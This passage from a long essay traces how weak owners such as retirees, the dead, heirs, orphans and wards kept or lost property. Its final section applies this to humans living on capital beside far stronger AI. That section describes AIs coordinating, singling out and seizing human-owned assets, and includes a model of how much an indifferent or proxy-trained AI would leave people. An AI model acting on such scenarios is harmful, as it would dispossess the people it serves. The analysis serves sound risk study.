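| Pensions of police and firefighters | 59% |
| Bonds backed by limited taxes | 34% |
| Borrowing from 2005–06 to top up the pension funds | 13% |
| Retirees' health insurance | 10% |

The pension figures make the cuts look deeper than they were, because the claims covered only the shortfall in the pension funds, and the funds already held a large part of the money needed to pay pensions. General retirees lost 4.5 per cent of their monthly pensions and all future cost-of-living increases, and some also had to return interest on savings accounts. Retired police and firefighters kept their full pensions but lost more than half of their future increases.

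Much of the money came from the state, private foundations and the city's art museum, which promised about $816 million over twenty years. In return, the city put the museum's collection beyond its creditors' reach. The pensioners had some leverage because the deal depended on their voting for the plan. But general retirees who voted no risked a pension cut of 27 per cent instead of 4.5 per cent, so they had little choice.

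Rhodes had to decide whether it was fair to treat pensioners better than most bondholders. He thought the city had good reason to maintain good relations with its workers, who would later be pensioners themselves, which is another example of role reversal. He also treated fairness as partly a matter of conscience, and many of the retired police and firefighters had no Social Security. Detroit's treatment of pensions therefore gives some support to both explanations. But the same retirees, with the same votes and the same relatives, recovered only a tenth of their claim for health insurance. Michigan's constitution had not protected that promise, and retirees over 65 could turn to Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people.

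### People whose place workers will never take

Hanson's comparison of humans with retirees and Assadi's argument that AIs will fear becoming obsolete both require *q* to be well above zero. If a group never changes places with those who pay, *q* is zero, and under the role-reversal formula workers have no reason to pay that group anything. They might still pay if they thought later workers would treat refusing to pay this group as a breach of the general rule, but Nestor's case suggests that later workers would not.

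Adults who have been too disabled to work since birth are close to being such a group, since no healthy worker can become one of them. In the United States many of them rely on Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment to poor people who are old, blind or disabled. In 2025 the most a single person could receive from it was $967 a month, while the average retired worker received about twice as much from Social Security. Retired workers could collect Social Security regardless of their savings, but a single person usually lost Supplemental Security Income if she had more than $2,000, a limit that had not changed since 1989.

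Retired workers' contributions explain part of the gap. The smaller payment still shows that voters will support people whose situation they will never share, though at a lower level and on stricter terms. But even these people have parents who work and vote, and any worker might have a disabled child. A group without such ties could probably expect less support.

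## Heirs, and why the living enforce the wishes of the dead

Dead people have even less leverage than adults who have never been able to work. They cannot vote, sue, take revenge or confront anyone who cheats them. Yet if a widow leaves her house to a nephew, a court will normally see that he gets it, even if her children want it. The enforcement of wills therefore looks like the clearest counterexample to the view that legal protection depends on bargaining power.

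But the nephew is alive, wants the house and can hire a lawyer. To find out whether anyone is protecting the widow herself, we need cases where nobody living gains from carrying out her wishes, or where powerful people gain from ignoring them.

### How English landowners won the right to make wills

Testamentary freedom is the legal power to decide who receives one's property after death. In medieval England most land passed automatically to the eldest son, whose lord could demand payments when he inherited. Landowners avoided both by transferring land to friends who promised to follow their instructions after they died. The king lost the most because he was lord to many great landowners, and Henry VIII largely closed the loophole in 1536.

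Landowners resented the change, and it was among the northern rebels' grievances later that year. The Statute of Wills of 1540 was a compromise. It let landowners leave two thirds of the land they held by knight service, a tenure that had once carried military duties, and all the land they held by the most common other free tenure. The king kept his income from the remaining third. English people gained a general right to leave land by will because living landowners were strong enough to bargain for it.

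Many countries whose law descends from Roman law still limit people's freedom to choose their heirs. Under a rule called forced heirship, France reserves half of an estate for an only child, two thirds for two children and three quarters for three or more. In most American states, a parent can leave an adult child nothing. French owners do not seem to feel less secure than American ones, so a country can evidently protect people's property during their lives without letting them choose all their heirs.

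### Why keep a promise to someone who has died?

*A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand* (Hirsch and Wang, 1992) reviews the reasons philosophers and lawyers have offered for respecting wills. John Locke thought people had a natural right to leave property to others. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone replied that if an owner's rights lasted one moment beyond his death, he could direct his property for a million years.

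The other reasons concern what living people gain. Suppose a woman of seventy has 100 and expects to need 60. If she can choose who will get the other 40, she has more reason to keep it, or to have earned it at all. However, people also save out of habit or for prestige, and heirs who expect 40 may work less themselves. A will also gives relatives a reason to look after her. But poor families care for their parents too, and some people who hope to inherit give unwanted attention. She probably knows which of her children needs the money most. And if the law forbade her to leave it to that child, she might give it away before she died.

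Adam Smith gave piety as another reason the living enforce the wishes of the dead. He thought people took pleasure in carrying out a friend's last wishes, but that their respect for a will wore off within a few years, and often within months.

| Reason for respecting a will | Gift to a living daughter | Gift to an unborn great-grandchild |
|---|---|---|
| It encourages saving | Applies | Applies, though John Stuart Mill thought the effect small |
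| It rewards care in old age | The daughter can provide care | The great-grandchild cannot |
| The owner knows what the heir needs | Usually | No |
| A ban would be hard to enforce | The owner could give her the money while alive | The gift depends on courts to carry it out |
| Piety | People who knew the owner may feel it | Probably nobody who knew the owner is left |

Hirsch and Wang conclude that only the argument about saving still works for the unborn.

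Living people might also respect other people's wills so that later generations will respect theirs. This resembles the pension bargain, except that everyone is certain to take the other side eventually, because everyone dies. Unlike a worker, who eventually learns whether her pension will arrive, a testator (a person who makes a will) never learns whether anyone followed her will, so she can gain only confidence while she is alive. Hirsch and Wang doubt that this motive protects strange wills. Most people want to leave their money to their families, so they lose nothing if courts set aside eccentric instructions. People with eccentric wishes are therefore a separable group, like the foreign merchants whose losses did not alarm native merchants.

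### Wishes that help nobody alive

Louise Johnston of St Louis left instructions to tear down her house and sell the land. The house was worth about $40,000, but her heirs would have received about $650 from the land after paying for the demolition. Neighbours sued, and in 1975 a Missouri appeals court stopped the demolition. No living person stood to gain much from her wish, and the judges saw no good reason for it.

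The law professor Ray Madoff describes a wider contrast in *Immortality and the Law* (2010). American law lets the dead control money for generations, but it gives them much less control over what happens to their bodies, and nobody can sue for libeling them. But many states let a dead celebrity's heirs charge for the use of her name and picture. The heirs can make money from her image but usually not from her good reputation, so the contrast fits the profit view better than the idea that the law respects the dead in general.

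Wills often have to give way to the needs of the living. A 1975 English law lets courts award part of an estate to a relative or dependant whom the will did not reasonably provide for. When Melita Jackson died in 2004, she left most of her £486,000 to three animal charities with which she had little connection, and nothing to her estranged daughter, who lived partly on state benefits. In 2017, after years of litigation, the Supreme Court gave the daughter £50,000. The charities, which could afford to defend the will throughout, kept most of the rest.

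The rule against perpetuities limits how long the dead can control property. In its classic form, a gift is void unless it is certain to take effect or fail within twenty-one years of the death of somebody alive when the will took effect. A man can leave a farm to his son for life and then to the son's children when they turn twenty-one, but not to whichever descendant is the eldest in two hundred years. The period roughly covers the lives of people he could have known and the childhood of the next generation. After that, the living regain control, much as one would expect if they had been respecting the wishes of someone they knew.

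Gifts to charity can last for ever, but courts can redirect them under a doctrine called cy-près (French for "as near as possible"). Francis Jackson of Boston died in 1861 and left money to campaign against slavery. After abolition, a Massachusetts court redirected the money to educating freed people, which is probably what he would have wanted. The judges could have given it to his heirs instead, so their decision is some evidence for the conscience view.

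Other disputes depended more on what powerful living people wanted. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to help people in Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco. Within a few years the shares were worth more than $250 million, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties. Marin's officials fought the request, and it failed in 1986. Albert Barnes had ordered that his paintings stay where he had hung them, outside Philadelphia. His foundation ran short of money, and large donors offered to help if the paintings moved into the city. A judge approved the move in 2004.

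Governments also take a share of what the dead leave. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, note that Congress first taxed inheritances to help pay for the Civil War, did so again for the war with Spain, and turned to taxing estates during the First World War. Congress has never imposed a general annual tax on living people's wealth. The Constitution makes such a tax difficult, and living owners, unlike dead ones, can respond to a tax by working less or moving abroad.

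### Prayers for the dead

Before the Reformation, wealthy English people often left land to pay priests to say Mass for their souls, believing that the prayers shortened their suffering in purgatory. Many of these endowments, called chantries, were meant to last for ever. In 1545 Henry VIII needed money for wars with France and Scotland, and Parliament passed an Act that let him take chantry property. He apparently still believed in the prayers, since the will he made the following year paid for daily Masses for his own soul. His power to take chantries ended when he died in January 1547, and he had not taken many by then.

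The ministers of his young son, Edward VI, were Protestants who rejected purgatory. The Chantries Act of 1547 called the belief a superstition and gave the Crown the property of more than two thousand chantries and similar foundations. The Act promised money for schools and the poor. The government kept some schools open, but it was at war with Scotland again and sold much of the land. It paid pensions to the priests, who, unlike the dead founders, could complain.

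Henry's Act suggests that the Crown wanted the property before it gave up the belief in prayers for the dead. The change of belief made the taking easier, because Protestants did not think the founders' souls would suffer without the prayers and did not want such prayers for themselves. Living people who stood to lose property were better protected. The MPs for Lynn and Coventry objected that the 1547 bill would also take their towns' guild lands, and they dropped their opposition when the government promised to return them. Landowners went on making wills and buying chantry land, so they evidently didn't fear that their own bequests to their children would be taken next.

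### Can a government abolish inheritance?

The plots that Indians kept after Congress divided their reservations had more owners in each generation, partly because the government held legal title and made the land difficult to sell or divide. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Irving* (1987) describes a forty-acre tract, worth $8,000, that had 439 owners. The tract brought in $1,080 a year, and administering it cost the government $17,560. The owner with the smallest share was entitled to one cent every 177 years.

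In 1983 Congress tried to reduce the number of owners. If someone died owning 2 per cent or less of a tract, and that share had earned less than $100 in the previous year, it went to the tribe instead of the owner's heirs. Congress offered no compensation. Four members of the Oglala Sioux died that spring owning 41 such shares, worth about $4,600 altogether.

The dead could not sue, and the Secretary of the Interior, who would normally have represented their estates, was responsible for carrying out the new law. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore let the heirs argue the case on behalf of the dead, since the heirs would receive the land only if the dead had been entitled to pass it on.

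Several points favoured the government. The owners had kept full use of their shares while they lived and could have given them away, and hardly any had bought their shares as an investment. Members of the tribe would also benefit when it acquired other people's shares and could make better use of the land. But the law prevented owners from passing on their shares by will or through the ordinary rules of inheritance, even when the heir already owned part of the same tract and the inheritance would have reduced the number of owners. The justices held that this went "too far" and was an unconstitutional taking.

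The justices left Congress a good deal of power over inheritance. It could stop owners from dividing their shares further, and perhaps require anyone who wanted to keep a share from going to the tribe to make a will. The judgment was unanimous, but Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed with the reasoning. He pointed out that none of these four estates would have reduced the number of owners, so the majority had relied on the rights of hypothetical people.

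The ruling protected weak owners from the federal government, which supports the view that law can bind the strong. But it cost the government very little, and the justices may have had other owners in mind, since they stressed that the right to pass property to one's family went back to feudal times. The right they protected also belonged to living owners. The justices noted that for an owner of sixty-five, the interest in a property after her death makes up about 32 per cent of its present value. In 1997 the Court struck down an amended version of the law. Between 2012 and 2022 the government spent about $1.7 billion buying small shares from willing sellers.

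### Trusts that last for ever

Wealthy Americans can now control property for much longer than the rule against perpetuities once allowed. They usually use a trust, in which a trustee manages money for other people's benefit. Before 1986 a trust could pay income to a daughter and then to a grandson without estate tax when they died. That year Congress began taxing such transfers, but let each person put a fixed amount, originally $1 million, into a trust that would be exempt for as long as state law allowed it to last. The exemption reached $15 million in 2026. At the present rate of 40 per cent, a fortune taxed at three successive deaths would shrink to 22 per cent of its original size, while an exempt trust would lose nothing to these taxes.

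States began to abolish the rule against perpetuities for trusts, so that families could keep the exemption for ever through perpetual trusts, often called dynasty trusts. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach compared the trust assets that banks and trust companies reported in each state between 1985 and 2003. They estimate that abolishing the rule brought a state about $6 billion in additional trust assets, an increase of roughly 20 per cent. Seventeen states had abolished it by 2003, which implies that about $100 billion had moved. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that total is wide, from $11 billion to $200 billion.

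All of the measurable increase went to states that didn't tax the income of trusts from elsewhere, so their governments gained no direct revenue. Local lawyers profited, as did trustees, who could charge perhaps $1 billion a year on $100 billion. Alaska's law began with a fishing trip by two lawyers and a banker, who then persuaded the state's legislators to pass it.

People creating trusts had shown little demand for this power. *Perpetuities or Taxes*, a companion study, found that states which abolished the rule before the 1986 tax gained no extra trust business. For someone who creates a trust for a living grandchild's branch of the family, abolition matters only for his great-great-grandchildren, whom he will almost certainly never meet.

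Legislators sometimes had to ignore a principle in their state's constitution to help the trustees. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes state constitutions that call perpetuities "contrary to the genius of a free state". Nevada's voters refused in 2002 to remove their constitution's ban on perpetuities, but three years later the legislature allowed trusts to last 365 years. Sitkoff's later count in *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* finds that nearly half the states have abolished, or effectively abolished, the rule against perpetuities for trusts.

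Some lawyers think the old rule is no great loss. *Which the Deader Hand* argues that modern law has dealt with most of the problems the rule was meant to solve, and compares the rule to a medieval barber's amputation saw. Many perpetual trusts give each generation the power to end them. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach report that this clause is standard, although some clients leave it out because they want permanent control. Where the clause is present, the dead have gained less power than the word "perpetual" suggests, and those who gain most are living people who avoid tax or collect fees.

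### Land without a will

Families who cannot afford a lawyer may lose land because nobody made a will. When an owner dies without one, the children usually inherit equal shares in the whole property, and their shares pass to their own children. Lawyers call land owned this way heirs' property. In the American South, many Black families have owned land like this since the decades after slavery. Some made no will because they distrusted white lawyers and courts, and others because they thought that leaving the land to everyone would keep it in the family.

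The danger is that any co-owner can ask a court for partition, which means dividing the land or selling it and dividing the money. Suppose twelve cousins own sixty acres worth $300,000. One who lives far away sells his share to a developer for $10,000. The developer asks for partition, and a judge decides the land is too hard to divide and orders an auction. The developer is the only bidder with enough cash and pays $150,000. Each of the other cousins gets $12,500, less legal fees, for a share worth $25,000. Including the $10,000 for the first share, and after getting back his own twelfth of the proceeds, the developer has paid $147,500 for the whole property.

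Sales like this became more tempting when land rose in value, as it did on the Sea Islands of South Carolina after bridges opened them to resort development. The families had good titles and the law treated all co-owners alike, but letting one co-owner force out the rest favoured whoever had cash and a lawyer.

In *Black Land Loss*, Francis, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) found that farmland owned by Black farmers fell by nearly 90 per cent between 1910 and 1997. They value the loss since 1920 at about $326 billion, including forgone returns. The acreage is somewhat uncertain because the census figures from 1940 to 1964 covered all "nonwhite" farmers, according to their online appendix. The agricultural census also misses many owners who rent out their land. It counted 1.5 million acres owned by Black farmers in 1997, but a 1999 government survey found that Black Americans owned 7.8 million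 acres of rural land.

Nobody knows how much of the loss came from partition. Black owners also lost land through unpaid taxes, foreclosure, fraud and violence, and some sold willingly when they moved north. In an article for *The New Republic*, Rosenberg, Francis and colleagues (2022) argue that the US Department of Agriculture helped destroy Black farmers' wealth. For much of this period, most of the families who lost their farms could not vote, so Southern politicians had little to fear from them.

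In 2010 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, published the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act. The law professor Thomas Mitchell, one of Francis's co-authors, led the drafting. Under the Act, a court must normally have the land valued and let the other co-owners buy out anyone who asks for a sale. If they can't, the judge should divide the land if possible, and otherwise usually sell it on the open market rather than at auction. By 2026 more than twenty states had adopted the Act, including Georgia, Alabama, South Carolina and Mississippi.

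The Act costs a state almost nothing and also helps white families without wills, so legislators could pass it without giving up much. It also came after most of the land had been lost. But it would let the cousins keep their sixty acres by buying the developer's one-twelfth share for $25,000, if they could raise the money in time.

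## Children and other owners who cannot act for themselves

A child can own a house from the day her parents die, but she cannot sell it, sue a trespasser or hire a lawyer on her own. An adult has to manage the property for her, and that adult is usually the person best placed to steal it. The law has several ways to prevent such theft, but they all depend on someone else watching the adult.

### How the law restrains a guardian

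A guardian manages a child's property while the child remains its owner, whereas a trustee becomes the legal owner. Both have a fiduciary duty to the child, which means they must put her interests before their own and may not profit from their position without permission.

English judges strictly enforced trustees' duties to children. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of Romford market for a boy. The landlord refused to renew it for a child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him give up the lease and its profits, even though the boy could not have obtained the lease himself. If trustees could keep such leases, they would have little reason to try to renew them for the child.

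Courts can also require a guardian to file an inventory and regular accounts, but these help detect theft only if someone reads them. The law can give children time to sue after they grow up, though this helps only those who find out what they lost. Under an English Act of 1623, an owner normally had twenty years to recover land that someone else had occupied, but a child could still sue within ten years of coming of age.

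Suppose a guardian can steal 1,000, and if he is caught, a court will make him return it and pay a penalty of 500. If *d* is the chance of detection, he gains on average when (1 − *d*) × 1,000 is more than *d* × 500, which is true when *d* is below two thirds. If the court only makes him return the money, he gains on average unless he is certain to be caught.

### When the City of London was the guardian

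In London, the City government looked after the children of dead freemen, who were members of the City's livery companies, or trade guilds. By custom, a third of a freeman's estate went to his widow and a third to his children, and he could leave the rest as he liked. The lord mayor and aldermen, sitting as the Court of Orphans, supervised the children's third. A fatherless child counted as an orphan even if her mother was alive. The first case in the City's records dates from 1276.

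Ayres (2023), in *Women in London's Court of Orphans, 1660-1720*, describes the court's seventeenth-century procedure. The executor, usually the widow, gave the court an inventory of the estate. She could then keep the children's money if three other citizens stood surety for it, or pay it into the chamber, the City's treasury, which paid interest towards the children's upkeep. The sureties would have to pay if the widow lost the money, so they had reason to watch her, but nobody stood surety for money held by the City.

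The chamber mixed the orphans' money with its other revenue and spent it, although the aldermen seemed to have a strong reason to be honest. Charles Carlton, who wrote the main history of the court in 1974, pointed out that any alderman might die suddenly and leave children in the court's care. According to the History of Parliament's *London Orphans' Debt 1685-95*, the City attracted more deposits by offering 4 or 5 per cent interest, which it paid out of the orphans' money. Many orphans left their money in the chamber after they came of age because it seemed safe. Rebuilding after the Great Fire of 1666 strained the City's finances further. In September 1683 the City stopped payment, owing just over £600,000, of which £518,000 belonged to orphans.

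The prospect of role reversal probably failed to restrain the aldermen because the danger grew so slowly. An alderman who used deposits to cover one year's shortfall could expect the chamber to keep paying for years. His widow could also have found three rich sureties more easily than a poor man's widow could. In a petition reproduced by the online text collection Distant Reader, orphans complained that the demand for sureties forced most families to use the chamber.

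The City replied that families had been free to choose, and in 1691 it added that widows and executors might otherwise have wasted the money. Ayres found six widows who still held orphans' money when they died. The sample is small, but only one of them left an estate that could not pay its debts, which is a better record than the City's.

### How the orphans got some of it back

The City cut the interest it paid from 4 to 2.5 per cent and repaid the smallest claims. In a broadsheet, also reproduced by Distant Reader, it put the cost of repaying everyone it owed £55 or less at £10,673, about 2 per cent of its debt to orphans.

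About 1,400 orphans petitioned James II for help. The men who owed them money were still their guardians, so in *The Orphan's Case* they asked for a solution that would "not offend our Guardians, so as to make them our Enemies". Their mothers were less cautious. Widows went to the Guildhall in December 1687 to demand a hearing, and were described in a pamphlet as "very clamorous".

Carlton suspected that many of the campaigners were speculators who had bought orphans' claims cheaply, because few of their names matched the City's list of creditors. Ayres shows that some of them had a family connection. Edith Stanton, who signed a petition to the House of Lords in 1691, was a glover's widow with three children whose money was in the chamber. Her name had changed when she remarried, and she later bought her son's £200 claim. John Dowse was the son of a haberdasher whose estate had gone through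 the court, although another historian had doubted that he was an orphan. There were also real speculators, who may have helped the orphans by giving people with money a reason to want the City to pay.

Parliament argued about the debt for years, with the Tories mostly supporting the orphans and the Whigs supporting the City. A bill of 1693 would have limited the City to £10,000 a year for its running costs and used the rest of its income to repay its debts. It failed, and the Act that passed in 1694 was more favourable to the City. By then the City owed about £747,000, two thirds of it to orphans. The Act turned the whole debt into a fund that paid 4 per cent interest, or about £30,000 a year, but did not require the City to repay the principal. In 1695 the Speaker of the House of Commons lost his seat for accepting 1,000 guineas from the City to help pass the Act.

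An orphan with a claim of £100 could now expect £4 a year, or sell the claim. Even the interest did not arrive in full until after 1710, when someone who had been twenty at the default was in her late forties. Ann Wright, who was not a City orphan, had lent the chamber £600 at 5 per cent in 1682. City records from October 1695 credit her with the £600 and just over £94 in interest, about a quarter of what she would have earned at the original rate. The City finished paying off the debt in 1832.

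By the 1720s a duty on coal supplied two thirds of the fund's yearly income, so Londoners who heated their houses paid for much of what the City had taken. The orphans' recovery fits the power view fairly well, because by 1694 many of them were no longer children. They could petition and sell their claims, and a political party supported them.

### The heirs whose guardianship the king sold

Many larger landowners held land from the king by knight service. If one of them died before his heir came of age, the king took control of the land and could arrange the child's marriage. From 1540 the Court of Wards managed these rights and sold many of them. The buyer could keep most of the income from the land until the heir grew up, and he had little reason to look after woods and buildings that he would soon have to give back. Mothers often bought the guardianship of their own children to keep strangers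 from getting it. The historian Joel Hurstfield estimated that under Elizabeth I private individuals made perhaps three times as much from wardship as the Crown did.

English law already had a better rule for land held by socage, the most common of the other free tenures. The guardian was the child's nearest relative who could not inherit the land, and he had to account for the income. Lawyers said that making the next heir guardian was like giving a lamb to a wolf. The law could therefore provide for a guardian with nothing to gain, but it did not do so where the king wanted the revenue.

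Any father in Parliament might die young and leave his own children as wards of this kind. Parliament abolished the Court of Wards in 1646 and confirmed this in 1660, when it also let fathers name their children's guardians by will. It compensated the Crown with a tax on beer and other drinks. As with London's coal duty, ordinary consumers paid, in this case to free children from the Crown, which had been profiting as their guardian.

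### Foster children's Social Security

When an American worker dies, the worker's young child can usually receive a monthly Social Security benefit, which averages about $1,100 according to NPR's *Trump administration tells states to end 'orphan tax' on foster kids* (2026). Some disabled children receive Supplemental Security Income. The Social Security Administration pays the money to a representative payee, who must use it for the child. For a foster child with no suitable relative, the payee is often the state agency that looks after her. For decades, most states used this money to reimburse themselves for foster care, which they must provide free to other foster children. Justin Kasieta, whose father died when he was thirteen, told NPR that Michigan had taken $18,000 from him over three years.

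Foster children in Washington State challenged the practice under a federal law that protects Social Security benefits from "execution, levy, attachment, garnishment, or other legal process", and they won in the state's highest court. In *Washington State v. Keffeler* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that the agency had used none of these methods, either when it applied to become the payee or when it spent the money. Creditors normally need a court's help to reach someone's benefits, but the agency already held them as payee. The justices also worried that agencies would stop looking for eligible children if they could not use the money. On that reasoning, which resembles the profit view, some children receive benefits only because the agency gains from applying for them.

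In 2023 agencies received about $190 million as payees for foster children and saved an average of 12 per cent for them, according to a federal notice quoted by Project Milk Carton (2026) in *The Orphan Tax, Part II*. Many children did not know the money existed, so they could not object. In 2025 Alaska's Supreme Court ordered the state to tell them and to let them choose another payee, but Urban Milwaukee's *Wisconsin Takes Millions in Federal Aid from Foster Kids and Parents* (2026) notes that the court did not make the state repay an estimated $1.8 million. Choosing another payee helps only children who know a reliable adult. Losing in court also does little to deter a guardian who can keep what he has already taken.

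Journalists drew attention to the practice in 2021, and states led by both parties began to end it. By December 2025, eleven states and the District of Columbia had stopped taking survivor benefits. That month Alex Adams, a federal official who had ended the practice in Idaho, wrote to the governors of the other thirty-nine states. In November 2026 the US health department, HHS, announced that forty-one states had ended the practice. The exceptions were Connecticut, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania, Texas and Wisconsin.

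That count is somewhat generous because it includes states that had only "substantially reformed" the practice, and West Virginia, whose change takes effect in January 2027. It also covers only survivor benefits. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Ending the “Orphan Tax” Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that thirteen states save all of a foster child's federal benefits, including disability payments, and six save some of them.

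Conscience probably explains much of this reform, since foster children cannot vote and nobody else had a claim to the money. But the states gave up very little, since a federal estimate puts survivor benefits at 0.22 per cent of a state's child welfare budget (Keller 2026, *HHS says nine states*). Working parents can also imagine dying and leaving a child a benefit they paid for, which may be why survivor benefits have become safer than disability payments.

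### Adults under guardianship

Courts also appoint guardians for adults they find unable to manage their own affairs, such as people with dementia. The National Center for State Courts has estimated that about 1.3 million American adults have guardians, who control at least $50 billion. Nobody knows how much guardians steal, and in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded that the available data were not enough to determine how common abuse was.

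The U.S. Government Accountability Office's 2010 report on guardianship remains some of the best evidence of how abuse by guardians happens. Investigators found hundreds of allegations and examined twenty cases in which guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people. In twelve of the twenty, courts had failed to supervise the guardian properly. The investigators also invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and met the requirements for certification as guardians in all four states where they applied. They chose the twenty cases because abuse had occurred, so the report cannot be used to estimate how many guardians are honest.

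Attentive relatives do not always prevent abuse. In Nevada, a professional guardian named April Parks took control of Rudy and Rennie North's lives and savings in 2013, although their daughter lived nearby and visited them often. The daughter's complaints and those of other families helped expose Parks, who was sentenced in 2019 to sixteen to forty years in prison. Nevada has since given people facing guardianship a right to a lawyer. Many of the local people who should have watched the guardians of the Osage were profiting from the same system.

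### Do parents or courts keep children's property safe?

Most children own very little, and the adults who control it are usually parents who would rather give them money than take it, which helps explain why most children never lose property to a guardian. The historian Barbara Hanawalt estimated that abuse occurred in about 5 per cent of London's orphan cases between 1309 and 1428, though some abuse must have escaped the records. Caroline Barron and Claire Martin found that mothers were the guardians in 85 per cent of the fourteenth-century cases they studied, and that the court often left them alone. Parental care probably did more than the court to protect those children, although a mother who knew that the court could demand an account may have been more careful.

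The two explanations are easier to separate when a child's property is worth more than the parents' own. Jackie Coogan became a film star at six in *The Kid* (1921) and earned an estimated $3 million or more as a child. His father died in 1935, and his mother married the family's business manager. When Coogan sued them in 1938, most of the money was gone, and he recovered about $126,000. California law treated a child's earnings as the parents' property, so his mother could argue that she owed him nothing.

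Carlton thought most abuse of London's orphans also followed a widow's remarriage, though Ayres objects that he gave no count. A new husband could control the child's money without having a parent's affection for them.

California passed a law in 1939 that let judges order parents to save part of a child performer's earnings. California law now treats the earnings as the child's own and requires 15 per cent to go into a trust. In 2024 Illinois began requiring parents who earn money from online videos featuring their children to set some of it aside for the children. If the parents do not, the child can sue them after turning eighteen.

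## Which pattern humans would fall into beside far stronger AI

Suppose AI systems come to do almost all work better and more cheaply than people and run most machines and weapons, while people still own shares, land and savings and live on the income. People would then depend on AIs much as an orphan with an inheritance depends on her guardian.

No group has ever been in quite this position, but the table compares five features that help explain what happened to earlier weak owners.

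| Owners | Did the strong still need them? | Might the strong end up in their place? | Did the strong have kin among them, or care? | Did an outsider protect them? | Were they separable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English cottagers | For labour, but not as owners | Hardly | A little | No | Yes, by legal title | Lost the commons |
| Cherokee in the 1830s | No | No | Some churches cared | A court that could not enforce its ruling | Yes | Lost their eastern land |
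| Jews in medieval England | Less and less | No | No | The king, until Parliament paid him | Yes | Expelled |
| Small states since 1945 | Sometimes | Yes, for many neighbours | A little | Sometimes | No | Mostly survived |
| American retirees | No | Yes | Yes | Courts, weakly | No | Kept their pensions |
| Children with property | No | Their own children might | Usually | Courts | No | Usually kept it |
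| People living on capital among far stronger AIs | No | Doubtful | Unknown | Perhaps other AIs | Yes | Unknown |

The bottom row looks more like the Cherokee's than the retirees', but each entry in it is open to argument.

### Five doubtful entries

People may stay useful for longer than the table assumes. New kinds of work could keep appearing, and Mohseni cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thinks people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over machines. But a nurse paid only by other people has no leverage over AIs, because her wages come out of what people already own and AIs lose nothing if she stops working. American farmers kept horses and mules while they needed them, but most of the animals disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

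AIs will not become human, so they lack the reason young people have to protect the property of the old. They might still fear becoming obsolete, as Hanson and Assadi suggest, but that fear helps humans only if AIs see humans and obsolete machines as the same kind of owner. American voters who expected pensions, for example, did not identify with Ephram Nestor, who lost his Social Security benefits after he was deported for past membership in the Communist Party.

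The most hopeful possibility is that AIs would care about people. People are designing the AIs, whereas the Cherokee had no say in how Georgians were raised. Companies train AIs on human writing and can retire versions that treat people badly. It is unclear whether the concern this produces would last once an AI no longer had to please anyone.

There might be nobody stronger than the AIs to protect people, but one AI could protect them from another. People's power would then depend on that AI, and would last only while it gained from protecting them or cared about them. Edward I, for example, protected Jewish lenders until Parliament offered him more. Mohseni adds that AIs may bargain as one party if they are copies of one model or if a single company runs them.

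An AI could easily tell whether an owner was human, so anyone seizing property could single out human owners even in companies that AIs partly owned. If pension funds and AIs both held shares in a power company, the damage to the AIs might deter anyone from wrecking it, but those seizing property could cancel only the human shares and leave the company running. The Nazis did much the same when they transferred Jewish businesses to non-Jewish owners.

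### How much an indifferent AI would leave

Mohseni's model, published in November 2026, turns some of these features into numbers. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share *x*, their welfare is

1 − e^(−*sx*),

where *s* measures how much people can get out of the resources they hold. Before AI they had everything and *s* was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 5, they need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, because 5 × 1/5 = 1.

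An AI indifferent to people leaves them a share of at most 1 − θ + γ, where θ, its independence, is the fraction of its output it could produce without them, and γ is the fraction it would lose in a conflict. If γ is zero, the AI can leave people a fifth only while θ is below 0.8, assuming that sustaining human labour and institutions takes no more than a fifth of resources. If it took 30 per cent, θ would have to stay below 0.7.

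Once the AI needs nothing from people, they can keep a fifth of its output only if a conflict would reduce its full output by more than a fifth. People who could destroy 25 of an AI's 100 units of output would have enough leverage. If the AI's output grew to 2,000 units and they could still destroy only 25, they would be threatening little more than 1 per cent of it.

An AI that depends on people may also leave them worse off than before. If people have much more to lose from a breakdown and the AI bargains hard, it can offer them just enough to keep them working. Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62 per cent of them, some division would have left both an indifferent AI and humans better off than without each other, but bargaining produced such a division in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

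### How much it would have to care

In the model, alignment means the AI's concern for people, measured by the weight α that the AI gives to human welfare. The AI gives the remaining weight, 1 − α, to its own goal. These weights describe how the AI behaves and imply nothing about feelings. Capability, κ, is the output the AI gets from one unit of resources.

Leaving people a fifth costs a fully independent AI κ/5 in output and gives them welfare of 0.63. The AI gains from doing so only if

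0.63α > (1 − α)κ/5,

which means that α must be greater than (κ/5)/(κ/5 + 0.63).

| AI's capability (κ) | Human productivity (*s*) | Share people need | Output the AI gives up | Alignment must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 20% | 2 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 5 | 20% | 20 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 50 | 2% | 2 | 0.76 |

The exact values depend on the units used to measure welfare and output, so the pattern matters more than the figures. A more capable AI gives up more by leaving the same land and energy to people, so it has to care more about them to do so. In the bottom row, people can live well on much less, and the required level of care falls back to 0.76. Mohseni expects the AI's uses for resources to grow faster than people's ability to manage with less, since people will always need some land, food and energy. This is an assumption about the AI's goals that cannot be derived from the model.

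Training may also teach an AI to care about something developers can measure, such as whether people report being satisfied, instead of how well they live. If human welfare accounts for only half of that measure, an AI with a nominal alignment of 0.97 behaves like one with 0.94, which is too low in the middle row.

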